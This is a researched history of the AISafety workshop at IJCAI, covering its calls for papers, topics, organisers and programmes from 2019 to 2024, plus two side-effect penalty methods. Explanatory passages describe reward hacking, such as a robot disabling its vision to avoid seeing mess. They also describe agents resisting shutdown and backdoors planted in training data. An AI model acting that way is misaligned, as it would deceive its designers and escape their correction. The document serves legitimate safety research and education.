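# Research themes and calls for papers of the AISafety workshop at IJCAI

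## The workshop and what its first call asked for

AISafety was a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It ran six times from 2019 to 2024, each time alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large conference covering all branches of AI. Such a workshop is a small meeting at the conference's venue with its own subject, organisers and reviewers. The organisers announce it with a call for papers, a public notice of the scope, topics and submission rules. The first AISafety took place in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, and CEUR-WS published the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) online twelve days before it opened.

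The calls list topics from both safety engineering and AI alignment research. Safety engineers identify hazards in technical systems such as aircraft or chemical plants and show that the remaining risks are acceptably low. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people want, and many of them have in mind systems far more capable than today's.

### The organisers and the sister workshop

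Eight people from government research, industry, universities and non-profits ran the 2019 edition. Huáscar Espinoza worked at the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, the French atomic energy commission, and Freddy Lecue at the aerospace and defence company Thales. Xiaowei Huang (Liverpool), Han Yu (Nanyang Technological University), Cynthia Chen (Hong Kong) and José Hernández-Orallo (Universitat Politècnica de València) came from universities. Richard Mallah came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival and also sponsored the workshop. John McDermid, who directs a safety-engineering programme at York, spoke on the second day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*. He joined the committee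 for AISafety 2020, as did Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin.

Several of these people already ran another workshop, SafeAI, which met on 27 January 2019 in Honolulu at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang and Ó hÉigeartaigh organised it with Castillo-Effen. *SafeAI Workshop* (CSER, 2019) reports 22 papers and says the workshop was meant to embed safety in the wider field and give safety research a place to publish. In their 2020 call for papers, the SafeAI organisers called AISafety a "sister" workshop.

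AISafety's topic list is nearly a copy of SafeAI's list for 2019. Both have 18 topics in the same order, and 17 of them match, apart from one abbreviation that SafeAI spells out. The fifth topic is "Effect of uncertainty in AI safety" in the SafeAI call and "Explainable AI and interpretable AI" in the AISafety call. The organisers gave no reason for the change, but they were evidently still interested in uncertainty, since they kept it on SafeAI's list for 2020. SafeAI's 2019 list dates from 2018, as its submission deadline was 5 November 2018.

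The organisers made more changes to the guiding questions, which come before the list of topics. SafeAI had eight questions and AISafety had ten. The two new questions were how to evaluate AI safety and how features such as ethics, explainability and accountability relate to it. SafeAI's question about making systems "more ethically aligned" became one about whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality". That phrase may come from "Ethically Bounded AI", a keynote Francesca Rossi of IBM had given at SafeAI that January.

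### Scope, questions and rules

The organisers open the 2019 call by claiming that people are dropping out of the control loop and that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are "inadequate" for machine-learning systems that act on the physical world with growing autonomy. They give no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. An engineer can write down what a braking controller must do and check the code against each requirement, but nobody can specify in the same way what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. A neural network learns that from examples, so there is no line of the specification to check it against. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a SafeAI 2019 paper with two of the organisers among its authors, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make a related point that formal methods in software engineering turn requirements into correct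 code, whereas an AI system's internal goal may differ from the task its designers had in mind.

The scope statement then asks researchers to consider how the safety problems of present-day systems relate to those of more capable future ones, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review had appeared at IJCAI the year before, so the conference had already covered the subject.

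A safety engineer might ask four of the ten guiding questions about any new technology: how to build trustable software architectures, where existing methods fall short, what safe human-machine interaction requires, and what industry has learned. Three more concern assessment, namely how to characterise systems by their risks, how capability and generality affect the level of risk, and how to evaluate safety at all. Two involve ethics, and the last is a call for "technical visions and paradigm shift articles". This call suggests that the organisers thought the field still lacked a settled framework, a view they stated outright in their later project to map the field.

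Authors could submit a full technical paper of six or seven pages, a position paper of two to four pages, or a proposal for a technical talk, which needed only one page. A separate category of position papers contributed to the mapping project. Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. Review was single-blind, so the reviewers were anonymous but the authors were not, though authors could choose to anonymise their papers.

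### The 18 topics

The organisers invited papers on any aspect of AI safety and gave the 18 topics as examples, without defining them. Readers have to infer the meanings from other sources, mainly papers that the organisers wrote or cited at the time. Some of the wording is odd, but four topics begin with a loose, often human-sounding phrase and end with the name of a technical problem, as in "Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem". These topics are usually easier to understand by starting with the technical problem.

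**Building and checking systems.** "Safety in AI-based system architectures" concerns how to arrange components so that a mistake by a learned one does not cause an accident. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a helicopter flown by a learned policy, with a hard-coded routine that takes over and climbs when the helicopter gets too close to the ground. "Continuous V&V and predictability of AI safety properties" refers to verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need. Engineers traditionally do most of this before release, but a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one they checked. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a single late modification can void the whole validation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo later returned to the problem with Pacchiardi,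 Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, which objects to treating AI systems as "frozen artefacts". "Runtime monitoring and (self-)adaptation of AI safety" involves checking the system while it operates. A monitor on a delivery robot might detect that the camera images no longer resemble the training data, and slow the robot down.

**Regulation.** "Regulating AI-based systems: safety standards and certification" is the topic most concerned with institutions. A standard sets out what developers must do or show, and a certifier confirms that they have done it. The hard part is deciding what evidence to require. For ordinary flight software, an authority can ask for tests that trace back to written requirements, but a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image needs another kind of support. One candidate is an assurance case, a structured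 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

**Explanation and accountability.** "Explainable AI and interpretable AI" covers two ways to understand a decision. A short list of rules for granting loans is interpretable because a person can follow it directly. Researchers explain a large neural network, which is not interpretable, with a second tool that might show which features of an application counted most. "Self-explanation, self-criticism and the transparency problem" seems to go further and cover systems that explain their own decisions and flag the weak points. A diagnostic program might explain why an X-ray suggests pneumonia and add that the image is too blurred to be sure. "Accountability, responsibility and liability of AI-based systems" is about who is responsible for harm. If a car hits a cyclist because its vision model misread the scene, the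 cyclist might have a claim against the carmaker, the supplier of the model or the person in the driving seat.

The topic "Human-machine interaction safety" covers hazards that arise between a person and a machine even when the machine works as designed, such as a driver who comes to trust a lane-keeping system and stops watching the road. "Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem" concerns how to supervise a system when human judgement takes a lot of time. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training run, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can score well on these while doing the job badly. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments in which an agent sees its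 reward on only 10% of its attempts and has to learn almost as well as if it saw the reward every time.

"Avoiding negative side effects in AI-based systems" is about damage that the stated goal does not mention. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path. Designers cannot list every such hazard in advance, so Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty on changing the world. The naive version penalises the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$. This fails because the agent then resists all change, including changes made by other people. A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, so that the agent is penalised only for its own effects. But passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box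 can cause harm.

"Reward hacking and training corruption" includes agents that collect reward without doing what the designer intended. This matters most in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can collect that reward by disabling its vision. "Training corruption" is a less standard term that presumably covers faulty or tampered data and feedback, such as a backdoor that an attacker plants in the training data. CSER reported that an IBM team had won SafeAI's best-paper award for a method of detecting backdoors.

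Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish the two properties named in the topic "Role and effectiveness of oversight: corrigibility and interruptibility". A system is interruptible if its operator can halt it, and corrigible if the operator can modify it or update its goals. They also ask whether the system cooperates when the intervention conflicts with its goals. This case is difficult because an agent that earns reward only by finishing a task has a reason to avoid a shutdown signal.

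Catastrophic forgetting is a well-known defect of neural networks in which training on a new task can wipe out what the network learned on an old one. "Loss of values and the catastrophic forgetting problem" apparently extends this from skills to norms. For example, a household assistant might learn to keep a family's conversations private, then lose the habit as updates train it to be quicker and more forthcoming. This reading fits the survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in which a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its design specification.

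Distributional shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. After a shift, they want a model to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly. "Confidence" in the topic's title thus means the probability a model attaches to an answer, and "self-esteem" is best read as the system's estimate of its own competence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that a system's knowledge of its own capabilities and limitations could be very helpful for safety, but that it may bring some degree of self-awareness. The topic also includes out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs unlike the training data.

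The topic "Safety of AGI systems and the role of generality" closely matches a research project that Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh led with money from the Future of Life Institute. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* contrasts a machine translation system with a versatile assistant that takes on more and more household tasks. The investigators ask whether the assistant's breadth is itself a source of risk, separately from how well it does any one task, and whether a general system with limited capability is safer than a more capable narrow one. Authors could address these questions without believing that AGI was near.

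**Evaluation, education and experience.** An evaluation platform is a common set of tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers small simulated environments that each isolate one problem, such as side effects, reward gaming or distributional shift. Two learning algorithms tested in these environments became quite good at collecting the visible reward, but failed the problems where that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. The topic "AI safety education and awareness" includes operators and the public as well as researchers. For example, a translation mistake in a manual can lead people to misuse a system that works correctly. For the last topic, the organisers asked for experience with safety-critical systems in use in industrial processes, health, cars, robotics and critical infrastructure. A hospital's account of why staff ignored a warning system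 would fit this topic.

### What the list borrows and what it leaves out

The alignment half of the list draws heavily on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, scalable oversight deals with an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often, and safe exploration and distributional shift concern problems that arise in learning even when the objective is right. AISafety's list includes four of these five problems under almost the same names. It omits safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent try unfamiliar actions without disaster. For example, a robot may experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The organisers did not explain the omission, which is surprising because Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration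 was arguably the most studied of the five.

AISafety's organisers differed from the 2016 paper more deliberately on scope. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside policy and fairness to concentrate on accidents, and it focused on practical problems with current machine learning because discussion of superintelligent agents could become speculative. The organisers wanted the workshop to cover liability, certification and AGI together.

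Four other subjects that a reader might look for also have no topic of their own. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Value alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour agree with what people want or ought to want. The words "uncertainty" and "reinforcement learning" do not appear on the list either. None of this shut the work out, since the list was open-ended and the existing topics could take it:

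| Subject without its own topic | Where an author could submit it |
|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Negative side effects; runtime monitoring |
| Adversarial examples | Continuous V&V; reward hacking, where the attack fools a learned reward |
| Uncertainty | Confidence and distributional shift; runtime monitoring |
| Value alignment | Loss of values; reward hacking; AGI safety |
| Reinforcement learning | Side effects; reward hacking; corrigibility |

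The call may omit reinforcement learning because it lists problems rather than techniques. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complained that safety research leaned too heavily on one kind of system, the RL agent with separate training and test phases, and wanted problems studied across many designs. A list of problems suits that aim. This does not explain why the call also omits value alignment, which is clearly a problem and was part of a session title by August, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. Searching the call for these terms would therefore give a poor idea of what the workshop accepted.

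The organisers also wanted the workshop to cover ethics. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, told SafeAI's participants that the community must be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. Later evidence suggests that this was feasible for some subjects and harder for others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 AI safety papers with those of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. AISafety's organisers had included the part of ethics that engineers could most easily share. Their list of 18 topics covers transparency and weak governance, which concerned both groups, but omits fairness, although the ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and bias.

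Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found the two literatures growing more alike, with safety moving towards ethics, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar. Their comparison applies imperfectly to AISafety because they left out safety papers about particular applications, such as electrical grids, and the workshop's last topic invited such papers. Their warning about "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue without engaging with each other's ideas, is still relevant. The plan for AISafety's first day offered some protection against this by having authors give short pitches and then discuss their papers on a common panel.

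### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers gave the second day in Macao to their own project, the AI Safety Landscape, an attempt to agree on a map of the field. Invited speakers pitched the map's "dimensions" and panels discussed them. In *AI Safety Landscape*, slides from February 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that the project was necessary because AI safety was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering and people from different backgrounds did not share a terminology. They planned a series of workshop reports on the needs, practices and gaps in each subfield. These might grow into a body of knowledge, an agreed reference of the kind established professions have.

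Other groups were already mapping the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape* shows how threads of technical research fit together. York's safety engineers were compiling a body of knowledge on autonomous systems, and DeepMind had divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Espinoza and colleagues listed all three as related initiatives and planned to coordinate with them.

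At a second meeting, on 6 February 2020, participants favoured an interactive online knowledge base with different entry points for researchers, industrial engineers, regulators and lay readers, but were unsure whether it should be a wiki. They found policy and governance missing from the draft categories and wondered whether ethics needed its own category. They also debated whether AGI belonged on the map. Espinoza and colleagues recorded the argument in favour, that many AGI problems, including value alignment and explainability, have analogues in present systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and some of its problems would not arise in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term. The debate concerned the premise of AISafety's own scope statement, and participants had still not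 settled it six months after the first workshop.

The meeting ended with offers of help from people at more than a dozen organisations and a plan to publish a specification within a couple of months. The next day's SafeAI programme had a ten-minute progress report and a session on the Landscape. Few results are documented after that. *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) is a two-page paper on the project in the workshop volume of a conference on dependable systems. By the autumn of 2021 the project had a successor in name, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS), which still aimed to develop a consensus-based, interactive knowledge base of terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on them. The directory entry *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) lists the consortium as active, and the entry was created and last updated on the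 same day, 1 October 2021.

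## How the calls and programmes changed from 2019 to 2024

The calls for 2019 and 2020 included a separate category of position papers for the AI Safety Landscape, which the organisers dropped for 2021. They changed little else in those years. The list of 18 topics was identical in the first five calls, and the organisers first added to it in 2024.

| Year | Questions | Topics | Changes from the previous call |
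|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 18 | First call |
| 2020 | 10 | 18 | Added: an invitation to submit papers that IJCAI had rejected; a plan for a journal special issue |
| 2021 | 10 | 18 | Removed: position papers for the Landscape. Other position papers grow from 2–4 to 4–6 pages |
| 2022 | 9 | 18 | Removed: the question on "bounded morality". Added: a statement on systems engineering |
| 2023 | 9 | 18 | Added: in-person attendance only; authors may keep papers out of the proceedings. Removed: the special issue |
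| 2024 | 11 | 21 | Added: generative AI and large language models in the scope; "How to safeguard GenAI/LLMs/ML?"; three topics; humans "on" and "out of" the loop. Restored: the question on "bounded morality" |

### Small edits, 2020 to 2023

Much of this stability probably comes from copying. One guiding question in the 2019 AISafety call begins "How do AI system feature for example ethics", and the other five calls repeat the error. Organisers who reused the page may not have reconsidered every item on it, so the fact that corrigibility was still listed in 2023 is weak evidence that they particularly wanted papers on it that year. Their edits are better evidence of what they wanted, because someone had to decide to make them.

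The 2020 AISafety call still had the Landscape category, but the next call, *AISafety 2021* on the submission website EasyChair, has only general position papers. Low demand may be the reason, since the Landscape session in the 2020 proceedings has only one paper, and one of its two authors, McDermid, was also an organiser.

For 2022 the organisers cut the question of whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality". In EasyChair's *AISafety 2022* they also added that the workshop seeks "a new perspective of systems engineering", which treats AI and safety engineering as a whole and considers ethical and legal issues. Other evidence fits poorly with reading these two edits as a turn from ethics to engineering. The organisers kept the question on how ethics, explainability and accountability relate to safety. They also opened that year's programme with a session on fairness, bias and accountability,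 according to CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (2022), even though fairness has never been on the topic list. In 2024 they restored the "bounded morality" question in its original words. Gabriel Pedroza, then of the French research institute CEA LIST, headed the list of organisers in 2022 and again in 2024, so a change of leadership can't explain both the cut and the return.

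Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was an organiser up to 2021 but not in 2022. In 2023 Mallah, from the Future of Life Institute, moved to a new steering committee along with four other long-standing members. From then on, nobody on the organising committee came from an organisation concerned mainly with extreme risks, but the alignment topics stayed on the list.

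EasyChair's *AISafety 2023* repeats the scope, questions and topics of 2022 but changes the conditions for authors. All presenters had to attend in person, because the organisers could not guarantee streaming and thought a hybrid meeting would be too much work. Authors could also keep accepted papers out of the proceedings. The organisers explained that CEUR-WS is archival, so nobody can withdraw a paper once it is published. Authors might have good reason to opt out if they hoped to publish the same work at a larger conference.

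### The merger with Safe RL

The 2023 edition was a joint event with Safe RL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning first held at IJCAI 2022. David Bossens (Southampton), Bettina Könighofer (Graz), Sebastian Tschiatschek (Vienna) and Anqi Liu (Johns Hopkins) organised it. In *2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023*, they argue that reinforcement learning's successes in Atari games and Go rest on strong assumptions about the environment. A program can lose a million games of Go while it learns, but a robot can't rerun an experiment after a catastrophe.

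Safe RL's *AI Safety* gives "a more compelling programme" as the reason for the merger. The two groups shared a programme and a schedule, but each kept its own committee, selection criteria and deadlines. Authors in 2023 could therefore respond to either of two quite different calls.

Safe RL's *Call for papers* lists ten topics, all within reinforcement learning, whereas AISafety's organisers had listed problems and left the technique open. It also defines safety, which no AISafety call does. Under its broad definition, a safe agent damages neither itself nor its surroundings, causes no major financial loss or harm to society, and breaks no laws or social or ethical norms. The ten topics include safe exploration, the one problem from Amodei and colleagues' list that AISafety's organisers had left out in 2019. Others are predicting constraint violations and deciding what to do when an agent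 has no safe option left, as when a drone loses power above a crowd. The merger added no topics to AISafety's own list, which still omitted safe exploration in 2024.

AISafety accepted full papers of seven to nine pages and reviewed them single-blind, while Safe RL accepted extended abstracts of at most three pages, including references, and reviewed them double-blind. Safe RL's organisers allowed work under review elsewhere because they planned to post papers on their website rather than in formal proceedings. The merger gave Safe RL contributors the option of publishing in the CEUR-WS volume, but only if their work was original and not also submitted elsewhere.

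Few Safe RL contributors seem to have published in the joint proceedings. Safe RL's part of the programme had two invited and four contributed speakers, but dblp's listing for *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* has only one paper in the session called "Safe RL". One other paper in the volume, in a session on robustness, has reinforcement learning in its title. Even if both papers came through Safe RL's call, at least two of the four contributed talks have no paper in the proceedings.

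### The 2024 call

In the earlier calls, the danger came from machines that act on the physical world. EasyChair's *AISafety 2024* added generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The organisers wrote that these "may compromise human values with harmful or untruthful responses", so a system could now be unsafe because of what it tells people. The new question "How to safeguard GenAI/LLMs/ML?" follows from this concern. The organisers were fairly slow to make the change, since the 2023 call mentions neither generative AI nor language models, although its deadline fell about half a year after the release of ChatGPT.

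Of the three new topics, "Detection and mitigation of AI safety risks" is so general that almost any paper at the workshop would fit it. "Mixed-initiative control frameworks" is narrower and covers systems in which either the person or the machine can take the lead, such as a surgical robot that usually follows the surgeon's hand but can block a movement towards an artery. The third topic covers ways to comply with recent AI regulations and standards, especially by validating properties such as robustness, reliability and controllability. The list already had a topic on standards and certification, which could include papers on what the rules should be. The new topic is about how developers can show that a system meets existing rules.

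The organisers changed the topic "Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem" to "Human-in/on/out of-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem". In the usual sense of these terms, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. The change brings the topic closer to the scope statement, which had included a warning since 2019 that people were dropping out of the control loop. The organisers also added aerospace to the sectors in the topic on practical experience and removed critical infrastructures, possibly because IJCAI had a separate workshop on AI for critical infrastructure that year.

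The additions had a modest effect on the programme. One of the four sessions was on generative AI, with one paper on detecting out-of-distribution text and another on detecting AI-generated text. Neither title suggests work on preventing the harmful or untruthful responses that the scope statement describes. No paper title mentions mixed-initiative control or compliance.

Invited speakers did discuss compliance. Konstantin Dmitriev gave a keynote on how aviation rules for machine learning have developed, with a worked certification case. Loïc Cantat gave the other keynote, on the findings of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. Yonah Welker gave a shorter talk on policy and "ability-centered" AI. The programme gave each keynote 45 minutes, the invited talk 25 and each paper ten. Excluding the debates, this came to 115 minutes for the three invited speakers and 80 for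 the eight papers.

### Sessions and papers

The number of papers in each session is in brackets. DNN stands for deep neural network.

| Year | Session titles | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Safe Learning (2); Reinforcement Learning Safety (4); Safe Autonomous Vehicles (3); AI Value Alignment, Ethics and Bias (4) | 7 posters, 1 invited | 21 |
| 2020 | Adversarial Machine Learning (3); AI Safety Landscape (1); Safe and Value-Aligned Learning in Decision Making (3); DNN Testing and Runtime Monitoring (4) | 5 posters | 16 |
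| 2021 | Trustworthiness of Knowledge-Based AI (2); Robustness of Machine Learning Approaches (3); Perception and Adversarial Attacks (3); Qualification / Certification of AI-Based Systems (3) | 7 posters | 18 |
| 2022 | AI Ethics: Fairness, Bias, and Accountability; Safety Assessment of AI-enabled Systems (short presentations); Machine Learning for Safety-critical AI; ML Robustness, Criticality and Uncertainty (short presentations); AI Robustness, Generative Models and Adversarial Learning; AI Accuracy, Diversity, Causality and Optimization | Not established | Not established |
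| 2023, with Safe RL | Robustness of AI via OoD and Unknown-Unknowns Detection (2); AI Robustness, Adversarial Attacks and Reinforcement Learning (3); AI Governance and Policy/Value Alignment (1); Safe RL (1); AI Trustworthiness, Explainability and Testing (2) | None | 9 |
| 2024 | AI Safety Assessment: Validation Methods and Techniques (2); AI Robustness: Adversarial Learning and Security/Privacy (2); Safety of Generative AI: OoD and Human vs Machine Generative Detection (2); AI Robustness: Resilience to Noise and Soft Errors (2) | None | 8 |

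Judging by the session titles, robustness became much more prominent. Sessions with "robustness" or "adversarial" in their names had none of the 13 session papers in 2019, 3 of 11 in 2020, 6 of 11 in 2021, 5 of 9 in 2023 and 4 of 8 in 2024. Sessions named for value alignment had four papers in 2019, three in 2020, none in 2021, one in 2023 and none in 2024, although corrigibility, reward hacking and AGI stayed on the topic list. Alignment researchers may have stopped submitting, or the reviewers' choices may have changed, but a list of accepted papers isn't enough to tell which.

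The shift is probably real, but the session titles make it look larger than it is. The organisers grouped papers by topic after accepting them, so some papers fit their session's title only loosely. In dblp's listing for 2019, a robustness paper on how natural perturbations mislead neural networks is in the session on autonomous vehicles. No session in 2021 has alignment or AGI in its title, but the posters in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* include "Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence" and a paper on chess as a testing ground for question-answering "oracle" AIs.

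The total fell from 21 papers to 8, partly because the 2019 figure includes seven posters and an invited paper. Session papers fell from 13 to 8. The 2024 edition lasted one day, while the organisers had planned two in 2019, but the second was for the Landscape. The in-person rule may also have put off authors who could not travel.

The first three volumes of proceedings show what the organisers planned, because CEUR-WS published them before the workshops took place. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* came out on 16 July 2020, for a meeting that had been postponed from that month to January 2021. The later three volumes came out between seven weeks and four months after the event, and authors in 2023 and 2024 could choose to withhold their papers.

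### Submissions and acceptances

*The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions and 8 acceptances, a rate of 72%. All eight papers are in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2024*, so no author used the opt-out that year. Submission figures for the earlier editions are not established, so it is not possible to identify a trend in acceptance rates.

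The nearest comparison is with AISafety's sister workshop, SafeAI. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48 submissions, from which the reviewers chose 17 full papers and 11 posters. SafeAI accepted 35% of submissions as full papers, about half of AISafety's rate. This doesn't show that AISafety had lower standards, because it took no posters in 2024 and so its reviewers could not accept a middling paper as a poster, as SafeAI's could. With posters included, SafeAI accepted 58%. AISafety also had only 11 submissions, so a single decision moved its rate by nine percentage points.

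The difference in size is harder to dismiss. SafeAI drew more than four times as many papers in 2023 as AISafety did in 2024, although all eight of its organisers were on AISafety's organising or steering committee in 2024. SafeAI also had more on alignment, including a session on deep reinforcement learning and a panel on AGI and alignment with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent advocate of alignment research. These organisers could evidently still attract such work in early 2023, so its decline at AISafety was probably not due to a loss of interest on their part. However, the comparison is not conclusive, because the two workshops met at different conferences and 18 months apart.

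The organisers reused text in their prefaces, as they did in their calls. The introductions for SafeAI 2023 and AISafety 2024 open with the same long paragraph, and the SafeAI preface describes its questions as the main topics of "the series of AISafety workshops". SafeAI 2023 also had a session with the same title as one at AISafety 2022, "Short Presentations - Safety Assessment of AI-enabled systems".

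In the 2024 preface, Pedroza and colleagues write that the workshop's topics "this year have been enriched by a particular focus on Reinforcement Learning". This misdescribes the programme, since none of the titles of the eight papers, the keynotes or the invited talk mentions reinforcement learning. The sentence would suit the 2023 joint workshop much better and may be left over from it, or the organisers may have hoped for such papers and not received them.

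### IJCAI in 2025 and 2026

AISafety is not among the 28 entries on IJCAI's workshop list for Montréal in August 2025, and no title on the list contains the word "safety". The closest workshops are on deepfake detection, explainable AI, trust in societies of agents, and the assessment of adaptive AI systems. The list does not include the workshops at a satellite event in Guangzhou, China, which AIhub's *What's coming up at #IJCAI2025* (2025) describes.

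AISafety is also missing from IJCAI's list of 40 workshops for 2026, one of which was cancelled. The conference met that year in Bremen, jointly with the European AI conference, ECAI. IJCAI gives no reason for the absence in either year. The organisers may not have applied, or IJCAI may have turned them down, and neither would rule out a later edition.

Safety was much more prominent among IJCAI's workshops in 2026 than the year before, though workshop titles are only a rough guide to what their organisers wanted. The first IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI ran for two days, as did TRUST-AI, the second European workshop on trustworthy AI. The name of the former suggests AISafety's oldest concern, learned systems that act on the physical world. RobustifAI was about making generative AI "Reliable, Safe, and Human-Centric", which comes close to the question AISafety's organisers added in 2024.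 A half-day workshop covered the safety of AI-generated content, considering both the model and the content. It was in its second edition, so it was not a renamed AISafety.

Another workshop, SAFER, had a goal much like the Landscape's. According to IJCAI, it brought together researchers, practitioners, policymakers and students to write a roadmap for trustworthy "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The alignment half of AISafety's list has less obvious successors. VALE, a one-day workshop on "value engineering", may have covered some of it, but no title on the 2026 list mentions AGI, corrigibility or reward hacking.

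## Accepted work on value alignment, reinforcement learning and AGI

Two papers from the first edition directly addressed the listed topic "Avoiding negative side effects in AI-based systems". dblp lists them consecutively in the 2019 session on reinforcement learning safety. The first came from DeepMind and the second from Oregon State University and Berkeley, and each team drew on the other's work.

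### Two penalties for side effects

Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising an agent for changing the world, but it was unclear what to compare the changed world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices. The designer picks a baseline state $s'$ to compare the present state with, and a deviation measure $d$ for the size of the difference. The agent then receives its task reward $r$ minus a weighted penalty:

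$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

A bad baseline makes the agent behave oddly. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent resists other people's changes, as Amodei and colleagues had foreseen. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent can undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase is broken in the baseline world. The "stepwise inaction" baseline avoids both faults by using what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To capture delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what follows from taking the action and from skipping it, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case.

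Their deviation measure is relative reachability:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, 0 if it can never reach $y$, and in between if reaching $y$ takes time. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access across all possible states.

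Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which could be random, and penalised any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent's adjusted reward $R'$ is its task reward $R$ minus this penalty, which they scaled and then weighted by $\lambda$:

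$$R'=R-\lambda\cdot\text{Penalty}/\text{Scale}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could still collect under $R_i$ after action $a$. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and Scale is the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Breaking expensive equipment gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers intended.

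Both teams tested a grid in which a crate blocks the short route to the goal. Pushing the crate down wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The following calculation uses invented numbers, except for $\lambda$ and the discount.

Suppose there are ten states, all reachable if the agent waits, and each counts as 1 if reachable and 0 if not, regardless of travel time. Pushing right cuts off two states and pushing down cuts off six, so the deviations are 0.2 and 0.6. If the detour loses 2 points, the agent takes it when $0.4\beta>2$, or $\beta>5$. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives 1 for both pushes because neither is exactly reversible. No value of $\beta$ then makes the detour worthwhile. In the experiments, the agent wedged the crate with the crude measure whichever baseline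 was used, while relative reachability came close to the best possible score.

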